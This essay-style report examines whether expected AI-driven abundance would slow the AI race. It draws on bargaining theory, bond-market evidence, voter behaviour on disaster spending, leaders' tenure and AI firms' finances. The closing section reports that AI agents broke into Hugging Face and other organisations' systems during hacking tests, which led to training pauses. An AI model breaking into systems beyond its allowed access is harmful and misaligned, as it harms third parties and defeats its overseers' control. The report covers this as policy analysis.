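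However, sharing the growth doesn't always stop firms from racing. Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's model the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. If α rises from 2 to 3, the firms' profits grow faster when they advance together, but the hazard below which they cannot sustain pacing rises from 0.5 to 1. Firms that could have paced will now race, because both expect more from growth and would lose more profit by slowing down. This is a problem for the argument from abundance, because rivals who don't want to defeat each other may still hurry towards wealth they would both enjoy.

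### Bargaining before a power shift

If abundance reduces racing mainly when the loser shares in it, the leader has to make its promise to share believable. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in trying to explain war. Since fighting destroys resources, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why rational states might fail to reach one.

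One reason is that states have secrets and an incentive to mislead each other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, so they saw little reason to make concessions. Japan had better information about both armies, and its chief of staff estimated that it had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. A government with a hidden AI capability could similarly expect more from a bargain than its rival thinks it deserves.

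A commitment problem can remain even when both sides know all the facts. Powell notes that Britain moved closer to war with Germany as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. To prevent an attack, Powell reasons, the side about to become stronger must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could secure by acting now. Powell (2004) turned the problem into a general mathematical condition for costly conflict in *The Inefficient Use of Power*.

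A simplified version shows how the condition works. Suppose two parties divide the same output in every period, and the discounted value of all periods together is 1. With a discount factor of δ, the present period accounts for 1 − δ of that value, and all later periods account for δ. The leader can hand over everything the parties produce now. It can't credibly promise more of the later output than the trailing party could force it to give. If that share is m, its best credible offer is

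(1 − δ) + δm.

The bargain fails if the trailing party could secure more than this by acting now.

Suppose the trailing party can secure 0.30 of the total value now but could force only 0.05 later. If δ is 0.9, the leader's best offer is 0.10 + 0.045, or 0.145, and the trailing party rejects it because it is less than 0.30. If δ is 0.7, the best offer is 0.30 + 0.035, or 0.335, and the two can agree. An agreement is possible only when δ is below about 0.74.

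Patience makes this bargain harder because patient parties put more weight on later periods, when the trailing party has little power. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argued that a long "shadow of the future", meaning that states care a lot about what happens later, makes an agreement easier to enforce. But it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will last. Rivals who expect to divide an enormous future total might therefore keep racing while they argue over the division.

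The value of δ also depends on how long the shift takes. A government with an annual discount factor of 0.95 has a δ of about 0.90 if power shifts after two years, but 0.70 if it shifts after seven. In the example, agreement becomes possible if the shift takes at least six years, because the leader can then hand over several years of output while the trailing party still has leverage. Slowing the power shift can make agreement possible even if no one becomes less patient.

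*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence. It treats commitment problems as a more important source of war risk than secrecy. This fits the example if the power shift takes two years. In that case, the trailing party would need to keep enough power to force the leader to hand over about 22% of the later output, instead of 5%, before it would accept a deal. A treaty or technical device that made promises binding could serve the same purpose.

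### A small share of a vast total

The example assumes constant output, but abundance would make output much larger after the power shift than before it. Suppose output is 1 now and 1,000 in every later period. At either discount factor, the leader's best credible offer is then about 5% of the total value. Impatience no longer makes a bargain possible, because what the leader can hand over today is tiny compared with what comes later. If the trailing party could secure 30% of the larger total by racing, accepting the offer would mean giving up most of what it could get.

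Even so, 5% of later output would be 50 times everything the parties produce today. If the trailing party's alternative is an attack that preserves its present position but prevents the expansion, it could gain far more by accepting the 5%. If its alternative is to keep racing, with a 30% chance of winning the whole 1,000, whether it should accept a certain 50 depends on what it would have if it lost.

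Under Drexler's logarithmic measure of utility, if losing would return the trailing party to a holding of 0.5, racing is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 4.9, so it should accept the offer of 50. But if it could still force the winner to give it 50 after losing, racing is worth as much as a guaranteed 123, and it should reject the offer. The two options are equally good if it would hold about 14 after losing. A small share can therefore satisfy a trailing party that expects to have almost nothing after losing, but not one that expects to live well whoever wins.

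The 5% also depends on the trailing party keeping enough power to claim it. If superintelligence left that party unable to force anything from the leader, the best credible offer at a discount factor of 0.9 would fall to about 1/9,000 of the total, and anything more would depend on the leader's goodwill.

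## Whether savers and bond markets already act on expected AI wealth

Savers face a simpler version of the choice that confronts rivals in an AI race. Someone who expects AI to make her rich in fifteen years can save less now, or borrow against her future income. She doesn't have to rely on a rival's promise or worry about being attacked if she spends too much, so her behaviour is a fairly direct test of whether distant wealth affects choices today. Saving and borrowing help determine interest rates, so any effect should appear in the bond market.

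### The Ramsey rule

Economists describe the link between expected wealth and interest rates with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, measures how much less people value a benefit because it comes a year later. Consumption grows at rate g, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, as in Drexler's logarithmic model, doubling someone's consumption halves the value they get from one more dollar.

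Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. The real interest rate is then 2% if consumption grows by 1% a year, and 31% if it grows by 30%. Someone who will consume 30% more next year values an extra dollar then at only about 77 cents today, before accounting for impatience. With impatience included, she will lend a dollar only if she gets back about $1.31. Many others would like to borrow for the same reason, and their demand pushes the rate up.

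Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to study what interest rates imply about expectations of AI. They considered AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. Either prospect should raise real rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die before they can use their savings. A risk of extinction has the same effect as extra impatience, so a risk of 1% a year adds about one percentage point to r. A high interest rate would therefore not show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction.

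Chow and colleagues tested the growth half of the argument with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. The yields on these bonds give a real interest rate without an estimate of future inflation. When professional forecasters expected growth over the next ten years to be one percentage point higher, real rates were about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample that used ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts, the difference was only 0.19 points. Comparisons of changes over time gave estimates from about 0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.53.

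The relationship was positive throughout, but growth forecasts explained at most 27% of the variation in rates, and usually 10% or less. Chow and colleagues also dropped observations in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so the remaining changes are far smaller than a 29-point jump in growth.

The evidence on catastrophe is less direct and comes mostly from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

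### How low rates should be read

In the January 2023 forum post that led to the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They said this could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The US ten-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, far below 31%.

But a rate of 31% would require near-certainty that growth was about to take off. Suppose instead that investors see a one-in-four chance that consumption will have risen a thousandfold in thirty years. With θ at 1, an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them then, so a thirty-year bond would be useful only in the other three-quarters of cases. They would pay about a quarter less for it, which would raise its yield by about one percentage point a year. A one-in-ten chance would add only 0.35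 points, which would be easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates.

Interest rates might also stay low because of what people value. Chow and colleagues accept that if people cared only about their consumption relative to everyone else's, they would have no reason to save less when growth enriched everyone equally. New goods could have a similar effect if they kept extra money useful.

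### Bond yields when new models appear

Real interest rates have risen since the pandemic. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. In the example above, a one-in-four chance of abundance would produce a rise of roughly the same size, so the size of the increase alone doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

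Christensen and Rudebusch found that four daily estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points across the three-day periods around important AI releases. If news about AI had driven the overall rise in the rate, the estimates should have risen in those periods. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and news from Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. They call the rise a puzzle, though they acknowledge that their sample is short and that they may have chosen the wrong events.

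Andrews and Farboodi had already found the falls in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). A July 2026 revision examines 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Christensen and Rudebusch took their AI dates from this line of research, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

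Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, to separate good news from bad. After 17 of the releases, the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier, and yields fell clearly around those releases. Around the other 13, the changes in yields were small and statistically insignificant. For all 30 releases together, the result remains statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests when measured over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30 days.

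Investors seem to have responded to AI progress in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predicted. Under a simple version of the standard theory, the response implies that the average AI release either lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the total fall would be 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the annual chance. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors so much gloomier about growth, or so much more confident that nothing extreme would happen. Andrews and Farboodi also find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

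Investors may expect rapid growth but doubt that they will share in it. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, developed this idea in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). AI that automates most work would shift income from workers to owners of risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds might then save more because they expect to be poorer. In Maresca's main calculations, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

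Alternatively, AI may enrich people who save much of their income, and their demand for safe assets may push yields down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Lustig and Paron in The Two Cents, raises a third possibility, that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts and so make its bonds safer. The evidence for this is weak, because the price of insurance against a US government default changed little around the releases.

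Companies' investment plans give a different impression from bond yields. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer from large technology firms' spending and industry forecasts that expected economic growth is high but very uncertain. Firms can spend heavily on AI while bond investors seek safety, particularly if the two groups expect different shares of the gains. The bond evidence can't settle whether investors expect abundance, because they may expect a great deal of wealth that will go mostly to others.

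### Saving for a larger share

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) had earlier predicted that expectations of AI would raise interest rates sharply. Maresca assumes that AI replaces all human labour when it arrives and that households with more capital at that moment receive more of the AI labour. A household's allocation is proportional to (k/K)^λ, where k is its capital, K is the average household's capital, and λ measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, every household receives the same amount. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than another receives 10% more AI labour, and if λ is 4, 46% more.

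Suppose each household owns capital worth 100 and λ is 1. If one household cuts its spending and builds its capital up to 110, it will get 10% more AI labour than each of the others. If they all do the same, each gets the average amount again, and they have all cut their spending without gaining on one another. Maresca calls this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a contest, because the model fixes the total amount of labour.

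Interest rates rise even though everyone is saving more, because owning capital gives a household a claim on AI labour and owning bonds does not. A household that lends money gives up the chance to buy capital with it, so it demands a higher rate. Meanwhile, the extra capital lowers what each unit earns in production.

For the calibration, Maresca set productivity growth at 1.8% a year before transformative AI and 30% afterwards. He set θ at 1 and the households' annual discount factor at 0.99. For the arrival date he used two sets of probabilities, one based on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus, which gives more weight to an early arrival. The interest rates in the first year are as follows:

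| Effect of wealth on AI labour | 1-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Proportional (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Stronger (λ = 2) | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| Strongest (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

When wealth has no effect on the allocation, households' shares are secure and they behave much as the Ramsey rule implies. They run down their capital and consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years. When the allocation is proportional to wealth, households have to compete for their shares, so they start by saving about 80% of output, even though expected growth is the same.

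Nobody has observed anything like this. Maresca concedes that the savings rates are extreme and that most households probably don't share the forecasters' expectations. Real interest rates are also far below 10%. The model is therefore better evidence of how people who take these forecasts seriously could compete than of what ordinary savers are doing.

One critic objected that the result depends on how Maresca models the wealth from AI. In the model, AI raises productivity at a date that households cannot influence, and it does not add to the supply of labour. In reality, savings pay for data centres, which could bring transformative AI sooner and allow more of it to run. High saving might then increase total wealth and leave people better off.

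Maresca agreed that this criticism was reasonable and that his model omits the link between investment and the arrival date. He thought the link would be hard to represent realistically. But he said both mechanisms probably operate, and cited a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that there would be overbuilding because everyone would race. He added that his main claim was about interest rates, not whether people would be worse off.

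The objection weakens the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, but it is less reassuring about an AI race. If competitive saving speeds up AI, expecting future wealth both shortens the transition and intensifies competition during it. Whether people benefit depends on how much danger the extra speed brings, and the households in Maresca's model face no such danger.

### From households to governments and laboratories

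AI laboratories resemble Maresca's households in that their efforts to get ahead partly cancel out, as in Gan's model. But a leading laboratory can affect when AI arrives and how safe it is, while one household's saving has almost no effect on either. Governments resemble households even less, since they can also tax the winner, seize its data centres or attack a rival.

Bond prices are also a poor guide to what a government will do. A few well-financed investors who foresee rapid growth can move prices even when most people haven't thought about it, but a country would hold back in an AI race only if the officials in charge looked that far ahead. Investors in government bonds also have good reason to expect payment, because a government that defaults will find it harder to borrow again. A state trailing in the race would have no comparable assurance from the leader.

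Some officials already take expected AI wealth into account. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who modestly raised his long-term estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, believes AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower interest rates. Barr and Warsh agree that AI will make the economy more productive but draw opposite conclusions about policy. Neither had to give up an advantage to a rival to act on the forecast.

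The Ramsey rule helps explain why a promised share of AI wealth would mean little to a state that expects its citizens to live well whoever wins the AI competition. If their consumption grows by 1% a year, an extra $100 in ten years is worth about $82 to them today. If it grows by 30% a year, the same $100 is worth about $7, even though they are no more impatient.

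## Political leaders: terms of office, voters and spending on disaster preparedness

Disaster policy is better evidence than bond prices of how far ahead a president or party leader looks, because a government can pay for flood defences beforehand or compensate the victims afterwards. If leaders neglect even flood defences, which don't require a foreign rival's cooperation, they will probably find it hard to give up an advantage in AI for a share of later wealth.

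Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For most of the country's 3,141 counties, they counted the money received in the three years before each election. Relief spending was mainly direct payments, such as compensation for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, hurricane planning and training for emergency workers. They compared each county with itself over time, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the previous vote.

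Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on their votes. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that a 1% rise in relief nationwide, or about $122 million over four years, would win the party about 4,500 votes, at roughly $27,000 each. The relief result may partly reflect favouritism, since counties that had supported the president's party also received more relief, although the model's adjustment for the previous vote should remove much of this effect.

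Federal spending followed the votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two presidential terms, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next term by about $49.4 million, a return of $7.37 per dollar in a single term. Assuming that the defences lost 6% of their effectiveness a year and discounting later savings at 4% a year, they estimated a total return of about $15 per dollar. This is an average for past projects, and the next project would probably return less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

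### Whether voters are short-sighted

The study's results are less simple than its title, which suggests that voters care only about the present. Relief in the year before an election earned about as many votes as relief over the whole three years, so voters weren't just responding to the latest payment. They also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded relief only when it went to individuals. Money for clearing debris, which helps a whole community, had no detectable effect.

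*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters want prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. The survey also asked about a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. Raising spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief, even though respondents learned that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it.

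The two studies can both be right, because the survey told people what the governor had spent, while few real voters know how much their county receives for flood control. Gilens and colleagues suggest that prevention gets little publicity, partly because politicians underestimate its popularity. They also found that between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the 11 disaster-preparedness measures that state legislatures put on general-election ballots, compared with about 75% of the measures legislatures put on those ballots on all subjects. Eleven is a small number, but the result makes it hard to believe that voters simply dislike paying in advance.

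Voters may also favour relief because they doubt that preparedness works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in flood-prone southern Malawi to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates whose policies varied at random. Respondents favoured candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. But when they learned that the preparedness had limited the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. They also became more willing to reward preparedness after repeatedly seeing it succeed.

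Some programmes have won votes by delivering a noticeable benefit. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, studied a Mexico City programme that helped households cope with water shortages. Neighbourhoods that received it gave more support to the party running it than similar neighbourhoods that didn't, possibly because residents relied less on poor water sources. But relief from a persistent problem doesn't always win votes. California temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities*, a preprint on this policy, found no overall gain for incumbents, and only modest gains where insurance had previously been less of a problem.

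An agreement to slow AI development would have most of the features of policies that voters overlook. Its main benefit would be preventing a disaster, and voters would receive no direct payments from it. Abundance could eventually fund such payments, but voters would probably credit whoever was in office when the payments arrived.

### The risk of losing office

A leader who benefits from a policy only while in power discounts the future even if she is personally patient. If she has a 25% chance of losing office each year, she has a 24% chance of still holding it after five years (0.75⁵), so a payoff that far away keeps only 24% of its weight. The effect depends heavily on how secure she is:

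| Annual risk of losing office | Weight after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 25% | 56% | 24% | 6% | 1% |

Suppose again that racing brings an advantage worth 30 now, while restraint brings a share worth 100 later. At a 25% annual risk, a share that arrives in four years is worth about 32 to the leader today, so she will hold back, but she won't if it arrives in five. Her country might be willing to wait much longer.

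Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness avoids about $15 of damage. At the same risk of losing office, a president who counted only the damage avoided during her time in office would value that dollar at about $2, still twice its cost. The prospect of losing office therefore can't by itself explain why presidents neglect preparedness. They must also expect little credit for the damage their spending prevents.

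Leaders still care somewhat about what happens after they leave office, perhaps for the sake of their party, their country or their place in history. If a president gave half weight to what happened after she left, the payoff in five years would keep 62% of its value instead of 24%. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggested that an AI deal with China could define Donald Trump's legacy. A signing ceremony would also bring him credit immediately, even if the wealth came decades later. This could make a leader more willing to sign an agreement than to accept the burdens of keeping it.

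As in the extension of Drexler's model, a short horizon favours racing mainly when some of the rewards come early, such as investment in data centres or the prestige of having the best AI model. A short horizon also makes a leader less concerned about a disaster that would probably happen under her successor.

### Governments that did look ahead

Governments sometimes accept costs now for benefits after the next election. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He argued that governments are more likely to make such investments when they feel electorally safe, believe the policy will work, and can overcome opposition from the groups that would pay for it. Canada raised pension contributions from under 6% of covered earnings in the mid-1990s to 9.9% in 2003, and invested much of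 the extra money for future pensioners.

A government considering restraint in AI might be politically safe at home, but it would have less reason to believe its policy would work than Canadian ministers had with pensions. The ministers could estimate how many people would retire in 2030, and no foreign government could take the pension fund away. A government restraining AI would have to ask whether a rival would still honour the arrangement after becoming much stronger.

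In foreign policy, a longer horizon can make leaders more hostile. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein asks why established powers often cooperate with rising ones that may later threaten them. He argues that leaders put off a confrontation because cooperation brings benefits now, while the danger is distant and uncertain. A rising power that looks further ahead also has reason to avoid provoking a confrontation before it has grown strong. Once the established power's leaders begin to worry about the long term, they may start to compete.

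This agrees with the earlier bargaining example, in which patience made a deal harder to reach before a power shift. An American president who thought only about the next two years might be happy to trade with a China that was catching up in AI, while one who thought about the next twenty might try to stop it from catching up. Longer terms of office would therefore encourage restraint only if leaders expected to end up safe as well as rich.

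### Elected leaders and autocrats

An autocrat doesn't face elections, but the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that he can plan for decades only if he expects to stay in power. Such a ruler gains from his country's growth because he can tax it for years, while one who expects to fall soon has reason to seize what he can. An autocrat who loses power may also lose his freedom or his life, so he can have stronger reasons than an elected leader to put immediate survival first.

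Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese policymakers currently worry more about AI's political and social effects than about a threat to humanity's existence. They fear that AI could spread fake videos of leaders or help start a movement capable of toppling the Communist Party. A government with this fear may plan its chip industry decades ahead and still refuse a bargain that seems likely to weaken its control next year.

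Elected leaders have a different advantage. A president who expects to leave on a fixed date can hand a policy to an established party or put it into law, while an autocrat's policy may depend on his own survival. But neither system reliably makes a promise last, since the next president can also reverse the policy, as Trump did in 2018 when he withdrew from his predecessor's nuclear agreement with Iran.

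### AI forecasts and current leaders' time in office

Trump's second term ends in January 2029, and the US constitution bars him from being elected again. Xi Jinping does not have to leave office by a fixed date, because China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018. He is 73, and another five-year term as party leader from 2027 would take him to 2032.

Forecasts of advanced AI fall on both sides of these dates. In July 2026, the forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028, which is within Trump's term, and the first general AI system in October 2032. By then his successor would be near the end of a first term and Xi would be 79. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put the median expert forecast at 2050, assuming that general AI arrives this century. Its demanding definition required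 the AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The United States would hold six more presidential elections before 2050.

None of these is a forecast of abundance. Since inventions take time to spread, even AI that arrived in 2028 might do little for average incomes before Trump left office. It could still bring cyberweapons, military planning tools or a commercial lead during his term. If a short forecast is right, a leader may therefore still be in office for the rewards of winning but not for the rewards of sharing.

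If general AI arrives early, there will also be less time to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union needed two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, to agree on their first limits on strategic nuclear weapons. Talks of the same length that began in November 2026 would finish in May 2029, four months after Trump leaves office. If general AI arrived in 2032, there would be time for a treaty, but another president would have to support it. A smaller agreement could be quicker, and AI might speed up some of the technical work, although it couldn't make either government trust the other.

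### What Trump and Xi have said

Trump has described AI as a contest with a single winner. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to a September 2026 opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint. When the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, he dismissed the idea as a "sick conspiracy" against AI. These statements are consistent with a belief that the reward goes to whoever is ahead, which is the belief most likely to make expected abundance a reason to race. But they are also slogans, and a president may use slogans to win support for investment without having ruled out a deal.

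Beijing replied that "confrontation and vicious competition" would make AI hard to govern. Xi has since presented technology as a source of common prosperity. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) said that breakthroughs in emerging technologies were coming faster, and asked whether Asia-Pacific countries should work together or against each other. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reported that he called for closer cooperation on AI at the opening of the wider meeting in Shenzhen the same day. In July he had announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, described the organization as a public good for improving global governance.

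A country can call for this kind of cooperation without restraining its own AI development. If it is behind, it has much to gain from access to other countries' technology while it tries to catch up. Chan says Chinese AI companies are trying to move faster to narrow the gap with American models.

Officials in Beijing may also expect the decisive period to come later than many people in Silicon Valley do. According to Chan, leading American companies think that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that humans lose control of the process. Chinese companies, which have less computing power, believe this is still a long way off, and policymakers "seem to share that outlook". These policymakers concentrate on securing supplies and spreading AI through the economy. Chan's wording is cautious, and an opinion article is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe in private. If he is right, slowing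 down would require them to make sacrifices now to avoid a danger they consider remote.

If Xi expects abundance to arrive later, that could also cancel out the advantage of his longer tenure. An American leader with a 25% annual risk of losing office gives 42% weight to a benefit three years away, while a Chinese leader with a 5% annual risk gives 46% weight to one fifteen years away. The promised share would therefore influence both leaders by about the same amount.

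Chinese views may be changing. Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July 2026, and Chan reports that a senior cybersecurity official later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing incidents where American AI models had broken into other organisations' systems. The governments have also agreed to a dialogue on AI. Incidents like these break-ins can make a distant danger seem close, as Hurricane Katrina did for flooding in 2005. The following year, California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64% in favour, and 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. But by mid-2008, Healy and Malhotra note, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their main concern.

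## AI firms: competition, financing and the training pauses of 2026

Company executives answer to investors, who can sell their shares on any working day. Executives may give little weight to wealth ten years away if their investors care mainly about the next quarter, but patient investors let them spend heavily now to win a prize that arrives much later. Either attitude could lead a company to race, so it matters which one better describes the companies building AI.

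### Evidence on short-sighted companies

The best-known evidence of corporate short-termism is a survey in Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). They surveyed finance executives at 401 American companies, mostly in November 2003, and based their main results on the 312 companies that were clearly publicly traded. About 80% of the executives said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55% said they would delay a new project, even if this sacrificed a little value.

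Graham and colleagues also asked executives about a project that was worth doing, because it would return 16% to a company whose capital cost 12% and was no riskier than the rest of the business. Analysts expected the company to earn $1.90 a share. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the project would reduce earnings from $2.00 to $1.90 a share, but at 59% if the same project, at the same cost, would reduce them from $1.90 to $1.80. In the second case, the average at software and biotechnology companies was 51%.

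The executives believed a missed target would make investors suspect hidden problems, and many worried about their careers. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. So they weren't necessarily impatient themselves. They were answering hypothetical questions, though, and only about a tenth of those approached took part. The survey also followed the Enron accounting scandal, which may have made cutting real spending seem safer than adjusting the accounts.

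If the stock market causes this behaviour, private companies should invest more than similar listed ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared 2,595 listed American companies with 1,476 private ones of similar size in the same industries between 2002 and 2011. Private companies' annual investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets averaged 6.8% of total assets, against 3.7% for listed companies. Private companies also responded 4.4 times as strongly to new opportunities. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, private companies raised investment by about 1.2% of assets and listed companies by about 0.3%.

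Asker and colleagues found no difference in how listed and private companies responded to opportunities in industries where share prices barely reacted to earnings news. The gap was wider in industries where share prices were more sensitive. This suggests that shareholder pressure contributes to the gap, although the two groups also differ in many other ways. However, the 46 private companies in the earlier survey were about as willing as listed ones to delay a project to meet a target, so private ownership may not remove the pressure.

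The findings are hard to apply to a large AI company. Investment at the largest tenth of listed companies responded more strongly to opportunities than investment at the study's private companies. Asker and colleagues also had no data on research spending. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, used tax returns from a representative sample of American corporations and found that listed companies spent about 50% more on research and development, relative to their assets, than similar private ones. The two groups invested similar amounts in physical capital. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), reported that companies devoted a larger share of their investment to research after listing and a smaller share after going private.

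Even if a stock market listing made an AI company short-sighted, it might not speed up the race. An executive who cancelled a large training run to protect this quarter's profit would slow AI development. Competing at the frontier requires investors who will fund research long before they see most of the returns.

### Patient money and urgent deadlines

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have such investors. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September, Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion.

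Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) called the largest stock market flotation in history. The longer Chinese version, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

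These valuations make sense only if most of the profit is still to come. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its July level and it kept a quarter as profit, it would take about 92 years to earn $1.5 trillion. Some shareholders may hope to sell to someone more optimistic, but that buyer would also have to believe in large future profits.

Even with patient investors, an AI executive planning for 2035 may worry a great deal about a launch next month. Each generation of models costs more than the last, so a company may need to raise money again before the previous generation has paid for itself. The terms investors offer will depend partly on whether its latest model looks competitive. Business customers can also switch to another company's model, sometimes within days.

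A rough calculation shows why losing ground to a rival matters more than waiting. Suppose Anthropic's investors discount future profits at 10% a year. Delaying all those profits by six weeks would cut their present value by about 1.1%, or $16 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the delay let a rival permanently take a tenth of the profits, the loss would be $150 billion. In Gan's model, too, competition mattered far more than impatience.

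### From a pause pledge to actual pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

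This condition protects Anthropic from being overtaken by a rival during a pause. But it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when every company has the most reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same problem.

Several pauses followed anyway, after AI systems caused trouble outside the companies that built them. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, until 28 August.

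Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies were responding to problems they could already see.

Some employees thought this wasn't enough. In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards self-improving superintelligence.

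On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. A company can admit evaluators without falling behind its competitors, which may explain why both companies started with that measure.

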